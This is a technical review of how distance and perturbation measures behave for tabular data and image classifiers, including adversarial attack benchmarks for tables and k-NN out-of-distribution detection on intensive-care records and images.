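A designer can slightly increase a photograph's brightness or a customer's recorded age, but no marital status is slightly different from "married". Tables often contain many other categorical columns, such as occupation, blood group and type of network connection.

Most classifiers need numbers, so designers commonly use one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column. The row has a 1 in the column for its category and a 0 in the others. If the categories are single, married and widowed, a married customer has the values (0, 1, 0) and a single one has (1, 0, 0). The distance between them is

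$$\sqrt{(0-1)^2 + (1-0)^2 + (0-0)^2} = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$$

Changing one category therefore moves a row as far as changing a scaled numerical column by 1.41 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of age is 15 years, changing "single" to "married" moves the row as far as changing age by about 21 years. The distance is also the same for every pair of categories, so a nurse is as far from a doctor as from a pilot.

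Some designers instead scale each numerical column to between 0 and 1. This gives one-hot categories even more weight, because changing a category moves a row further than changing the age from the youngest customer's to the oldest's.

Some attacks limit the total distance a row may move. A small limit severely restricts changes of category, and a limit large enough to permit them also permits very large changes to the numerical columns, as He, Stevens and colleagues (2025) point out in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*. A perturbation test that chooses its changes by total distance has the same problem.

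An alternative is to measure the two kinds of column separately and add the results:

$$d(x, y) = \lVert x_{\text{num}} - y_{\text{num}} \rVert + w \times (\text{number of categories that differ})$$

The first term is the distance between the scaled numerical columns, and $w$ is the weight of a changed category. Suppose one past customer differs from a new one by 1.5 in the numerical columns and has a different occupation, while another differs by 1.8 and has the same occupation. If $w$ is 0.2, the first customer is nearer, at 1.7. If $w$ is 0.5, the first customer is at 2.0, so the second is nearer. The formula makes the weight explicit, but someone still has to choose it.

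### Rules and cut-offs

Any grid of brightness values is a possible image, even if it looks like noise, but many combinations of values in a table are impossible. The 2024 paper by He and colleagues gives the example of a table with columns for age and age group. Changing the age from 30 to 70 without also changing "young adult" to "senior" produces a contradictory row.

Simonetto and colleagues list rules of this kind for real datasets. In a table of web addresses, the length of the host name can't exceed the length of the whole address, and an address that contains "http" must also contain a slash. Their network-traffic data has 360 such constraints, including a limit of 1,500 bytes on the size of a packet. A system that checks these rules can reject an impossible row before it reaches the classifier, so measuring the classifier's response to such a row reveals little about how the classifier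 behaves in use.

Cut-offs cause a different problem, because a tiny change should sometimes alter the decision. Suppose a lender may not lend to anyone under 18. If a perturbation test changes an applicant's age from 18 to 17, a correct classifier should change its answer, but the test would wrongly count this as instability.

A k-NN test makes the opposite mistake. Suppose the lender's training data contains only adults and an applicant of 17 has an otherwise ordinary record. If age has a standard deviation of 15 years, a one-year difference adds only 0.07 to the distance, so the test will probably accept the applicant. Giving age more weight would help separate applicants of 17 and 18, but it would also increase the distance between customers of 47 and 48, who may be alike in every way that matters. A separate rule that rejects anyone under 18 solves the problem without measuring distance.

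### What happens when researchers perturb tables

Most of the evidence on perturbing tables comes from attacks rather than rejection tests, but both require deciding which changes to allow. Simonetto and colleagues' benchmark, TabularBench, covers more than 200 neural networks and five tasks: detecting botnets, malware and phishing addresses, and predicting loan repayment and survival in intensive care. They attacked the networks both with and without requiring the changes to follow the rules that link columns.

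For networks with ordinary training, resistance to attacks that ignored the rules did not predict resistance to attacks that obeyed them, so a designer who compared networks using the first kind of attack could choose the wrong one. Accuracy on unattacked inputs did not predict resistance to rule-abiding attacks either. On the loan data, two networks had accuracies of 68% and 66%, but rule-abiding attacks reduced the first to 0% and the second only to 54%.

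These attacks could normally move a row by a distance of at most 0.5. If the one-hot columns keep their values of 0 and 1, changing a category moves the row by 1.41, so the attacks could not change any category. A network could then pass the test without the test showing how it responds to a different category.

#### Attacks that leave categories alone

In *TabAttackBench*, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) measured which columns attacks change. They ran five gradient-based attacks, all developed for images, on four kinds of classifier. Three of their 11 datasets contained categories, encoded as one-hot columns. When the classifier was a neural network, four of the attacks changed many of the numerical columns but at most about 1% of the one-hot columns. On data about electricity prices, two of these four changed 99% of the numerical columns and none of the one-hot columns. A stability score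 based on such attacks would therefore measure almost only the numerical columns.

The exception was projected gradient descent (PGD), which changed about half of the one-hot columns. Many of the rows it produced must have been invalid, with fractional values or several categories at once. In He and colleagues' census data, one-hot encoding turns eight categorical columns into 99. A valid change of category alters exactly two of these, one from 1 to 0 and the other from 0 to 1, so changing all eight categories would alter only 16 columns. The high rate of change is therefore probably not evidence that PGD can handle categories, which is how He and colleagues interpret it.

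PGD's random starting point may explain the figure, because it shifts every column slightly, whether or not the shift helps the attack. If the attack then clips values to between 0 and 1, about half of the one-hot columns would return to their original values.

#### How invalid rows distort the results

Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, measured how much invalid rows can distort a result. Their tool, AURORA, treats a row as invalid if a one-hot column contains anything other than 0 or 1, or if the row has no category or several where it should have exactly one. They tested it on a tree ensemble that detects network intrusions from two numerical columns (the number of bytes sent and the longest gap between packets) and two categorical columns (the protocol and the state of the connection).

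One attack, HopSkipJump, changed the predicted label for 81.8% of 1,000 rows, but it treated the one-hot columns like pixels and gave some of them values as high as 247,739. In a second version, Silva and colleagues repaired each row after the attack by setting the largest value among each categorical feature's columns to 1 and the others to 0. This version changed 42.9% of the labels.

AURORA reduces the weight of a result when the altered rows lie too far from the originals. It adds the distance between the numerical columns to the number of one-hot columns that differ, and compares the total with a threshold:

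$$T = 2C + \sum_{j} \left| \text{median}(X_j) \right|$$

Here $C$ is the number of categorical columns and $X_j$ holds the scaled values of numerical column $j$. If the distance exceeds $T$ by more than $T$ again, AURORA multiplies the share of changed labels by

$$\frac{T}{20\,(x - T/2)}$$

where $x$ is the excess over the threshold. The unrepaired rows had a typical distance of 147.2 and the threshold was 4.03, so the multiplier was about 0.0014. This reduced the 81.8% to 0.12%. The repaired rows stayed below the threshold and kept their full 42.9%.

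The way a benchmark counts invalid rows can therefore bias the result in either direction. Counting them as successful attacks makes a classifier look too fragile, as the 81.8% does, while counting them as failures makes it look too robust, because attacks that produce impossible rows then seem weak. This probably explains why Simonetto and colleagues, who count invalid rows as failures, warn that ignoring the rules overestimates robustness, while Silva and colleagues warn that counting unrealistic rows overestimates vulnerability. AURORA's overall score shows how robustness can be overestimated. Against the most effective attacks, the classifier scored 73 out of 100 when the attacks ignored the rules and only 13 when they obeyed them.

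A valid row can still be far from the original, however. With two categorical columns, AURORA's threshold is always at least 4, and changing both categories adds exactly 4 to the distance. An attack can therefore replace both the protocol and the connection state without any penalty. The repaired HopSkipJump rows had a typical distance of 4.0, which suggests that many of them had changed in both. Such a row could exist, but it is hardly a slightly disturbed version of the same connection, and its true label might be different too. Some of the label changes counted in the 42.9% may therefore have been correct. That figure also comes from one classifier on one dataset.

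#### Perturbations that are too small for decision trees

Another attack in the same experiment, zeroth-order optimisation, changed no labels. It makes tiny changes to the input and uses the resulting changes in the output to estimate a gradient. A decision tree's output changes only when a value crosses a split point. If a tree splits income at 50,000 and has no other split point nearby, an increase from 51,000 to 59,000 has no effect, while one from 49,999 to 50,001 may change the output. The attack probably failed because its changes rarely crossed a split point.

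A perturbation test with very small changes could fail for the same reason. It would give nearly every row a perfect stability score, including rows the classifier labelled wrongly. The changes have to be large enough to cross some split points, so it is more important to know which larger changes are harmless.

### Nearest neighbours among intensive-care patients

In *Unmasking the Chameleons*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023) tested rejection scores on two public collections of intensive-care records, eICU (54,826 patients after filtering) and MIMIC-IV (18,180). They trained three kinds of neural network to predict from the first 48 hours of data whether a patient would die in hospital. For the k-NN test, they compared the networks' embeddings of new patients with those of the training patients.

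For far-OOD inputs, they trained on one collection and used patients from the other as the unknowns. For near-OOD inputs, they split a single collection, for example into known patients over 70 and unknown patients aged 70 or younger. The table gives the AUROC for k-NN distance and softmax confidence, and the best result from any of the 24 methods tested. Each column is named after the collection used for training.

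| Network and score | Far-OOD, eICU | Far-OOD, MIMIC-IV | Age, eICU | Age, MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, k-NN | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Simple network, softmax | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| ResNet, k-NN | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| ResNet, softmax | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Transformer, k-NN | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
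| Best of all methods | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that far-OOD detection appears almost solved for this kind of data. This is true of the best methods but less so of k-NN, whose AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.93 depending on the network and the collection. k-NN still did much better than softmax confidence. When trained on MIMIC-IV, two of the networks usually assigned higher confidence to patients from the other collection than to those from MIMIC-IV.

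The far-OOD result may also be easier to achieve than it sounds. The columns included the number of times staff had recorded each measurement, as well as the averages and extremes. A test might therefore identify the other collection partly from how often its staff recorded measurements, rather than from the patients' health.

Local outlier factor, another method based on neighbours, used the original columns and scored 0.97 and 0.99 on the far-OOD patients, higher than k-NN on any network's embeddings. The two methods use different formulas, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the embeddings. Still, it gives no sign that embeddings improve on the original columns here as they do for photographs. Training a network only to predict death does little to make it preserve other differences between patients.

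No method did much better than guessing when the known and unknown patients differed by age. Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that the two groups may overlap too much. A 69-year-old can have much the same heart rate and blood test results as a 71-year-old. But the groups differ by definition in recorded age, so a rule that checks only age would separate them perfectly. As with the 17-year-old loan applicant, a general measure of closeness misses this simple boundary.

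Other near-OOD patients were easier to recognise. When the known patients had started in the cardiovascular unit and the unknown ones elsewhere, k-NN had an AUROC of 0.73 with the simple network, 0.58 with the ResNet and 0.79 with the transformer. The ResNet was the best network for k-NN on far-OOD patients but the worst on these, so results on one kind of unknown patient don't reliably predict results on another.

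A further experiment multiplied one randomly chosen column by 10, 100 or 1,000, much like entering a value in the wrong unit. The AUROC of k-NN was between 0.57 and 0.70 for a factor of 10 and between 0.71 and 0.88 for a factor of 1,000. As the error grew, softmax confidence got worse at detecting it with the simple network and the ResNet, but better with the transformer. On eICU, the AUROC of softmax confidence fell from 0.41 to 0.14 with the simple network, whose confidence tended to increase with the size of the error, and rose from 0.51 to 0.71 with the transformer.

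Even with a factor of 1,000, no method scored above 0.92. This may be because multiplying zero leaves it unchanged, so some of the "unknown" rows may have been identical to known ones. Checking that each value falls within a plausible range would be a simpler way to catch many unit mistakes.

### Why an older benchmark flattered k-NN

Researchers who study outliers in tables have tested k-NN distance more broadly. Like a k-NN rejection test, an outlier detector learns from normal rows and scores how unusual each new row is. For several years, most researchers compared detectors on ADBench, a 2022 collection of 57 datasets. In a 2024 comparison on ADBench, k-NN came second only to DTE-NP, a method derived from diffusion models, which learn by adding noise to data and removing it.

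*MACRODATA* (Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2026) examined why such a simple method could compete with much newer ones. It found that DTE-NP ranks rows in exactly the same order as the average squared distance to the k nearest neighbours, so the two best methods in that comparison were both versions of k-NN.

Ding and colleagues also infer that most of ADBench's outliers stand out in many columns at once, because DTE and k-NN both did so well on it. DTE models outliers as normal rows with random noise added to every column, and k-NN weights every column equally.

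An example shows why k-NN works well on such outliers. Suppose a table has 50 unrelated columns, each with a standard deviation of 1. Each column adds 2 on average to the squared distance between two ordinary rows, so they are typically about 10 apart. A row with twice the usual spread in every column is typically 15.8 from an ordinary row, which makes it easy to detect. A row that is ordinary except for one value 4 standard deviations from the average is typically only 10.7 from an ordinary row, which is well within the normal variation. Yet a value that extreme turns up only about once in 16,000 rows if the column is bell-shaped, and in a real table it might be a sign of fraud.

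Nearly half of ADBench's datasets also had fewer than 20 columns, which favours distance-based methods, and some were near-duplicates. Ding and colleagues therefore built MacrOData, a benchmark of 2,446 datasets in three parts. OddBench contains real anomalies such as frauds and equipment failures. OvRBench uses ordinary classification tables, treating the largest class as normal and the others as outliers. SynBench contains artificial data, including outliers that break the usual relationships between columns without having extreme values.

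The table gives the average rank of seven of the 14 methods they tested. An average rank of 1 would mean that a method came first on every dataset. They ranked the methods by AUPRC (the area under the precision–recall curve), which is higher when a method places true outliers at the top of its list.

| Method | How it scores a row | All datasets | OddBench | OvRBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OutFormer | transformer pretrained on artificial tables | 4.8 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
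| EGMM | low probability under several mixtures of bell curves | 4.9 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| TabPFN-OD | error in predicting each column from the others | 5.2 | 6.1 | 6.2 |
| DTE-NP | average squared distance to the k nearest rows | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Local outlier factor | density compared with that around its neighbours | 6.2 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| k-NN | distance to the k-th nearest row | 6.7 | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Isolation forest | how easily random splits isolate the row | 9.6 | 8.4 | 8.0 |

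k-NN fell from second place on the older benchmark to seventh of 14 on the new one. Averaging over the neighbours helped, in contrast to the 2022 experiments on images, where it made little difference. DTE-NP came fourth overall and was close to the leaders on the real data. By AUROC, which Ding and colleagues also report, k-NN was among the best methods on OvRBench. The older benchmark thus exaggerated its strength, but k-NN is still a reasonable choice for many tables. Its results here are averages over five values of $k$ from 5 to 100, so a designer who chose $k$ well might do better.

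TabPFN-OD judges closeness differently, by predicting each column from the others and giving a high score to rows where the predictions are poor. A row with an age of 8 and an occupation of "surgeon" would score highly because each value makes the other implausible, even though neither is unusual alone. On the artificial outliers that break relationships between columns, TabPFN-OD had an average rank of 1.6.

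Ding and colleagues used a categorical column to identify the anomalies in each OddBench dataset, then removed all the categorical columns. The results therefore don't show how well k-NN handles a table that mixes numbers with categories, which is the hardest part of the problem.

The benchmark also shows that general measures of closeness miss useful information. A random forest trained on labelled outliers consistently did better than OutFormer, which had seen only normal rows, so the columns contained signs of fraud or failure that OutFormer missed. A model can learn from labelled outliers which differences matter, but a rejection test usually has to work without them.

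### Measurement error as a guide to fair perturbations

Some tables do have an equivalent of camera noise, because instruments and people make errors when they record values. Where the size of these errors is known, it gives a fair size for the perturbation. In Scher and Trügler's insurance example, an insurer can check whether a small measurement error would have changed its decision.

Suppose a clinic's classifier recommends treatment when systolic blood pressure is 140 or higher, and the readings have a standard error of 5. A perturbation test can make copies of a patient's reading and add random errors of that size to them. For a reading of 142, about 34% of the copies would fall below 140 and change the recommendation. For a reading of 155, only about 0.1% would. Rejecting the first case is useful because the clinic can measure the patient's blood pressure again.

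This approach also addresses several of the earlier objections. Each column gets a perturbation in its own unit, so the designer doesn't have to compare years with incomes. An age from a reliable birth certificate has almost no error, so the test leaves it unchanged and an 18-year-old applicant never becomes 17. For categories, the test can replace codes at the rate staff confuse them. If staff enter the wrong diagnosis code for 2% of patients, the test can replace the code in 2% of the copies with the codes they most often confuse it with.

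The test can handle rules between columns by changing only the measured values and recalculating the rest. For example, a patient who weighs 80 kilograms and is 1.75 metres tall has a body mass index of 26.1. If the test changes the weight to 81 kilograms, it should also change the index to 26.4.

The approach works only where someone has measured the errors, and these errors are not always random. People who report their own income may round it or leave some of it out, and adding symmetric noise would not reproduce either error.

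Measurement error is also much less useful for a k-NN test. It helps to show whether two readings could come from the same patient, but a k-NN test depends on how alike two different patients are. Dividing each difference by the column's typical error would put all the columns in a common unit, but the distances could be misleading. If a scale is accurate to 0.1 kilograms, two patients who differ by 5 kilograms would be 50 units apart. If blood pressure has an error of 5 mmHg, two patients who differ by 20 mmHg would be only 4 units apart, although that difference may matter far more to their treatment.

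## Where nearest-neighbour distance fails

A k-NN test accepts any input that lands close enough to the training data and rejects the rest, so it fails when an unknown input lands among the training points or a valid input lands far from them.

### New classes that resemble known ones

An unseen class often shares most of its features with a known one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) describes a network trained only on the digits 0 to 5. The network classified an 8 as a 3, although the embedding of the 8 was closer to the 2s than to the 3s. A person looking at these neighbours would see that none matched the input well. A k-NN test measures only the distance to the neighbours, so it accepts the 8 if they are close enough.

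The embeddings of unknown inputs can overlap almost completely with those of a known class. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a network trained on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it labelled with 95% accuracy. Fur and legs are enough to tell a cat from a truck, so the network did not need to learn how cats differ from dogs. In a plot of the embeddings, dogs overlapped almost entirely with cats. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. The experiment did not include k-NN distance, but no distance measure can separate embeddings that coincide.

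*BootOOD* (2025) points out that an unseen class may also fall between two known ones. Suppose two known classes have embeddings at right angles, and an unseen class lies halfway between them. When all embeddings are scaled to length 1, the unseen class is 0.77 from each known class. A class at right angles to both would be 1.41 away, so a distance threshold of 1 would reject that class but accept the one in between.

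Unusual training points can make the problem worse. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, divided the embeddings of ImageNet training images into typical ones near the overall average and extreme ones far from it. The extreme points were farther on average from known images than from photographs of unfamiliar plants and animals, measured along one dimension of the embedding.

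Their remedy limits how far each number in a stored embedding can be from its average. For example, if the average is 0.4 and the limit is 0.5, a stored value of 2.1 becomes 0.9. This reduced the FPR95 of k-NN on the plants and animals by 5.65 percentage points without making it worse on textures. The explanation for this improvement is less certain than the improvement itself, because a k-NN test depends on the nearest training points, not on average distances.

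Some apparent failures come from errors in the benchmark. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examined a benchmark whose "unknown" set included a class from the training data, so correctly recognising that class as familiar counted as an error. Correcting the mistake raised the measured AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

### When the embedding discards the difference

A k-NN test can even accept images that look nothing like the training data. For example, a network that sorts chest X-rays by disease is trained only on X-rays, so recognising an X-ray does not help it tell one disease from another. Training therefore does little to teach it to separate X-rays from other images, and it may map a photograph of a street to a point among the X-rays.

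A simple linear network shows how this happens. Suppose each training input is $x = ya + s$, where the label $y$ is 1 or −1, $a$ is the direction that separates the two classes, and $s$ is variation unrelated to the label. The embedding is $Ax$, and training penalises large values in the matrix $A$. Responding to directions at right angles to $a$ would increase the penalty without improving the labels, so the best $A$ ignores them. If an unknown input differs from a known one only by a shift $\delta$ in those directions, both have the same embedding:

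$$A(x + \delta) = Ax$$

In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) proved a more general version for training data from a single domain, such as X-rays or satellite images. If a network keeps only the minimum information needed to assign the labels, its embeddings contain no information about the domain. Real networks rarely compress their inputs that far, and the experiments did not directly measure how much information remained.

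A 2026 study by several of the same researchers measured how many directions the embeddings vary along. A ResNet-50 embedding has 2,048 numbers, but after the network was trained on six types of colon tissue, its embeddings varied mainly along about five directions. Six of the eight datasets showed a similar collapse. The exceptions were photographs of rocks and of household waste, which vary much more within each class.

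#### A limit on how far the scores can differ

In that study, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, also derived a limit on how much k-NN distances can differ after such a collapse. They split each embedding into a part that separates the known classes and a remainder in the discarded directions. Suppose known and unknown inputs differ by $\varepsilon$ in the first part, and the remainder has an average squared length of at most $\tau^2$ for both. Leaving out a constant that is never greater than 1, the theorem states

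$$W_1\left(S_{\text{known}}, S_{\text{unknown}}\right) \le \varepsilon + 4\tau^2$$

Here $S$ is the k-NN distance, and $W_1$ is the average amount by which one set of scores would have to move to match the other. If $\varepsilon$ and $\tau$ are both small, known and unknown inputs get nearly the same distances.

The last term should be proportional to $\tau$, which the proof in the paper's appendix also supports. Moving an embedding changes its k-NN distance by at most the distance moved. If each unknown embedding is paired with a known one, the two differ by about $\varepsilon$ in the class directions and by at most $2\tau$ on average in the others. This gives a bound of $\varepsilon + 2\tau$.

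For example, suppose all the known embeddings lie at one point and all the unknown ones lie 0.01 away in a discarded direction. Then $\varepsilon$ is 0 and $\tau$ is 0.01. The k-NN distances differ by 0.01, but the published formula allows a difference of only 0.0004. The main conclusion still holds, because $2\tau$ also shrinks as the collapse worsens.

A small difference can still be useful. In this example, any threshold between 0 and 0.01 would separate the two groups perfectly. The test fails only if the distances of known inputs vary too much for a difference of 0.01 to be detectable. Some of the difference also remains in real networks. With ordinary training, images from other domains had larger remainders than known images in 38 of 40 trials.

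#### Experiments on single domains

Both studies trained networks on about two thirds of the classes in each dataset, then tested them on the remaining classes and on images from other domains, such as handwritten digits, house numbers and textures. The table gives the AUROC of k-NN distance, averaged over ten datasets in the 2025 study and eight in the 2026 study. DINOv2 is a network pretrained without labels on varied images.

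| Study | Source of the embeddings | Withheld classes | Other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | ResNet-50 trained on the known classes | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| 2025 | Pretrained DINOv2 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 2025 | DINOv2 first, then ResNet-50 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| 2026 | ResNet-50 with ordinary training | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| 2026 | ResNet-50 with contrastive training | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| 2026 | ResNet-50 with teacher-guided training | 0.73 | 0.92 |

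An AUROC of 0.91 is poor for a task as easy as telling a handwritten digit from a slice of colon tissue. The k-NN test on the colon network had to reject 27% of the known images to catch 95% of the digits, but only 12% to catch 95% of chest X-rays, which a person would find more similar to the training data. The 2025 paper's abstract gives 53% for digits, but in the detailed results that number is the average for softmax confidence over eight sets of images.

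The 2025 remedy uses two k-NN tests. The first compares DINOv2 embeddings and rejects an image if its distance exceeds that of 99% of the training images. The second uses the classifier's own embeddings to look for unseen classes within the domain. On the colon images, the remedy reduced the share of known images rejected to 0.3% for digits and 0.2% for chest X-rays. However, every input has to go through a second network.

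Teacher-guided training, the 2026 remedy, needs DINOv2 only during training. It takes the DINOv2 embeddings, removes the directions that separate the known classes, and trains the classifier to predict both the remainder and the labels. This encourages the classifier to keep information about the domain. The method raised the AUROC for inputs from other domains from 0.87 to 0.92 with ResNet-50, but only from 0.877 to 0.883 when the classifier was based on DINOv2.

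Neither remedy helped much with withheld classes. Two types of tissue may differ just as subtly in the DINOv2 embeddings, and Yang and colleagues describe detecting unseen classes within a single domain as largely unsolved.

Contrastive training also did not help with other domains, although it had greatly improved k-NN in Sun and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10. Grouping images by class may lead the network to discard what the classes have in common. The 2025 study found the same disadvantage, but its contrastive networks were trained from scratch, while the others were pretrained on ImageNet.

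### Small differences hidden by large ones

Even when the embedding preserves the difference between known and unknown inputs, Euclidean distance may barely reflect it. Suppose known embeddings typically vary by 0.1 in a direction that separates the classes and by 0.001 in another direction. An unknown input is 0.05 from its nearest neighbour in the first direction and 0.01 in the second. Its total distance is 0.051, barely more than the 0.05 from the first direction alone, even though 0.01 is ten times the usual variation in the second direction.

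In *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026) proposed D-KNN so that such differences affect the score. D-KNN separates the directions in which training embeddings vary most from the rest and measures a k-NN distance in each group. It then standardises each distance using the mean and standard deviation for known inputs, and averages the two results.

In the example, suppose the first distance averages 0.05 for known inputs, and the second averages 0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.001. The unknown input would then score 0 on the first and 9 on the second, for a combined score of 4.5. A typical known input would score about 0.

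The table gives FPR95 for several networks and sets of unknown images. ImageNet-O contains photographs chosen because they mislead ImageNet classifiers.

| Network | Unknown images | Softmax confidence | k-NN | D-KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | Handwritten digits | 10.8% | 24.2% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | Handwritten digits | 2.8% | 31.3% | 2.3% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | Handwritten digits | 82.9% | 1.6% | 5.5% |
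| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Handwritten digits | 35.2% | 83.5% | 54.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Plants and animals | 53.9% | 62.6% | 47.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Textures | 67.1% | 11.9% | 15.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet-O | 100.0% | 64.9% | 74.5% |

With the two WideResNets, k-NN did much worse than softmax confidence on simple digits, and D-KNN fixed this. But the failure depends on the network. With DenseNet, k-NN missed almost no digits, and D-KNN did slightly worse. With ResNet-18, k-NN missed most of the digits, and D-KNN still missed more than half. On ImageNet, D-KNN reduced the average FPR95 over seven datasets only from 57.1% to 54.6%.

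Noise was a smaller problem for k-NN than the paper's abstract suggests. When Peng and colleagues added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-100 photographs, D-KNN distinguished the noisy images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.949. The abstract compares this with 0.797 for softmax confidence, but ordinary k-NN already reached 0.934.

Peng and colleagues also prove that D-KNN's errors disappear as the variation among known inputs approaches zero, provided a fixed gap remains between known and unknown inputs. Feature collapse makes that condition doubtful, because training may shrink the gap along with the variation. If both shrink at the same rate, dividing by the variation gives no further advantage.

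A designer also cannot tell in advance which directions will matter. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* tested Mahalanobis distance on four ImageNet networks, using only the directions that best separated known images from a particular set of unknown ones. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But for one network, a transformer, the directions that helped with one set of unknown images made the test worse on other sets.

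#### Tightening the classes

In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) tested CenterLoss, which pulls each class into a tighter group during training by penalising the distance between an embedding and its class average. Adding it to a CIFAR-10 network increased accuracy from 93.1% to 93.4% but lowered the average AUROC for unknown images from 0.948 to 0.937. Ray suggests that tighter classes make it harder to detect inputs that fall between them.

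The evidence for this is weak. The comparison used one training run of each version, and the difference of 0.012 is not much larger than the standard deviation of 0.0085 across five runs with CenterLoss. The score also combined Mahalanobis distance with two other measures, so the effect on k-NN distance could differ.

### When all distances are nearly equal

Distances between random points become more alike as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose each point consists of $n$ unrelated numbers drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. As in the earlier example with 50 columns, the typical distance between two points is about $\sqrt{2n}$. The standard deviation of the distance stays close to 1:

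| Dimensions | Average distance | Standard deviation | As a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 52% |
| 100 | 14.1 | 1.0 | 7% |
| 3,072 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.3% |

With 3,072 dimensions, as in a CIFAR-10 image, the nearest of 50,000 training points would typically be about 75 away and the farthest about 82, so a single extreme value is even harder to notice than it was with 50 columns. But neighbouring pixels in real images are strongly related, so the effect is weaker there than in this example.

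High dimensions also produce hubs, training points that are among the nearest neighbours of very many inputs. A point slightly closer than usual to the centre of the data is slightly closer to almost everything else. In 3,072 dimensions, a training point whose squared distance from the centre is two standard deviations below average is typically 77.4 from other points instead of 78.4. Distances vary so little that, with 50,000 training points and $k = 50$, this small difference would put the point among the neighbours of about 0.9% of inputs, roughly 90 times as many as for a point at the average distance from the centre.

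If $k$ is 1, a single hub can determine the score of many unrelated inputs. A larger $k$ reduces this effect on distance, but a hub can still distort the result of a test that checks labels, such as DkNN, because the hub's label appears in many lists of neighbours. Scaling every embedding to length 1 removes one source of hubs, which is variation in distance from the origin. But if the embeddings are concentrated on one side of the sphere, those in the middle of the group can still become hubs.

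These problems affect learned embeddings less, because the embeddings vary in far fewer directions than they have numbers. If the colon network's embeddings varied equally in five directions and not at all in the others, the standard deviation of the distances would be 32% of the average, compared with about 1.6% for 2,048 unrelated numbers. But this collapse into few directions can also hide unknown inputs.

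Ghosh, Harikumar and Rana (2025) note in *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation* that high dimensionality still affects distances between embeddings, and that searching several layers, as DkNN does, makes the problem worse. They do not measure how much this affects rejection tests.

### Rare inputs and stray training points

A k-NN test may reject valid inputs because they are rare. Suppose a digit classifier's training set contains only 30 sevens with a bar through them, and the network places them in a group of their own. With $k = 50$, the 50th neighbour of a new barred seven must come from outside this group. The distance to that neighbour may be large enough for the test to reject the new seven, even if the classifier classifies it correctly.

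The usual threshold, which accepts 95% of known inputs, can hide this problem. If barred sevens make up 2% of known inputs and the test rejects 80% of them, those rejections are only 1.6% of all known inputs, so the test can still accept 95% overall. A designer has to check the acceptance rate for each important group separately to find the problem. Collecting more examples of the rare group or using a smaller $k$ would help.

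However, a smaller $k$ makes the test more vulnerable to stray training points. When $k$ is 1, a single photograph of a wolf in a collection of dogs can make other wolves look familiar, while with $k = 50$ it would take about 50. Distance alone cannot distinguish 50 valid but unusual images from 50 that don't belong in the training set, so someone has to look at them.

Wrong labels change the distances between images only if they affect how the network is trained. Otherwise, a photograph of a husky labelled "poodle" stays the same distance from other images. DkNN is more sensitive to wrong labels because it counts the labels of neighbours.

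Outliers in the training data can also loosen the threshold. In the 2025 experiments on single domains, Yang and colleagues set the DINOv2 threshold so that 99% of training images would pass. The rock collection contained outliers such as a photograph of a marble countertop, and its threshold was often about 1.78, compared with 0.47 for colon tissue. Lowering the proportion that had to pass to 98% reduced the share of known rock images the test rejected while catching 95% of images from other domains, from 52.5% to 27.9%. The stricter threshold would also reject more of the rare but valid rocks.

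### Does distance answer the right question?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that better distance formulas cannot remove these failures, because an unusual embedding does not show that an input comes from a different source or that the classifier's answer is wrong. For example, a scan from a new hospital may get the right diagnosis despite having an unusual embedding. A classifier may also label an image of a dog "cat" even though the image's embedding is ordinary.

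Even a perfect estimate of how common each input is does not guarantee the best test for unknown inputs. Suppose each input is a single number, and that known and unknown inputs follow bell curves centred on 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. With unlimited training data, a k-NN test ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. Ranking larger numbers as more suspicious gives 0.92. The k-NN test does worse because it gives −2 and 2 the same score, although unknown inputs are rarely negative. But a designer would need to know where the unknown inputs lie to choose the better rule.

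Training with examples of unknown inputs can remedy this only if the examples resemble what the system will meet later. In one of the paper's experiments, a classifier learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then rejected bottles and cans but had trouble rejecting hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

The paper also uses a simple classifier, trained on the embeddings of both known and unknown images, to estimate the best result any distance test could achieve. Even with a very large version of DINOv2, its AUROC on a difficult set of unknown images was more than 5 percentage points below 100%. The paper calls this error irreducible, but the classifier could draw only a flat boundary between the two groups. A k-NN test can follow a curved boundary, so some of the error might be avoidable.

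*Decodable but Not Detectable* responds to the objection without disputing it, and describes its findings as complementary. It also reports a large gap between tests that have access to the unknown inputs and tests that do not. However, its correction of the faulty benchmark shows that poor results can have causes that are easier to fix.

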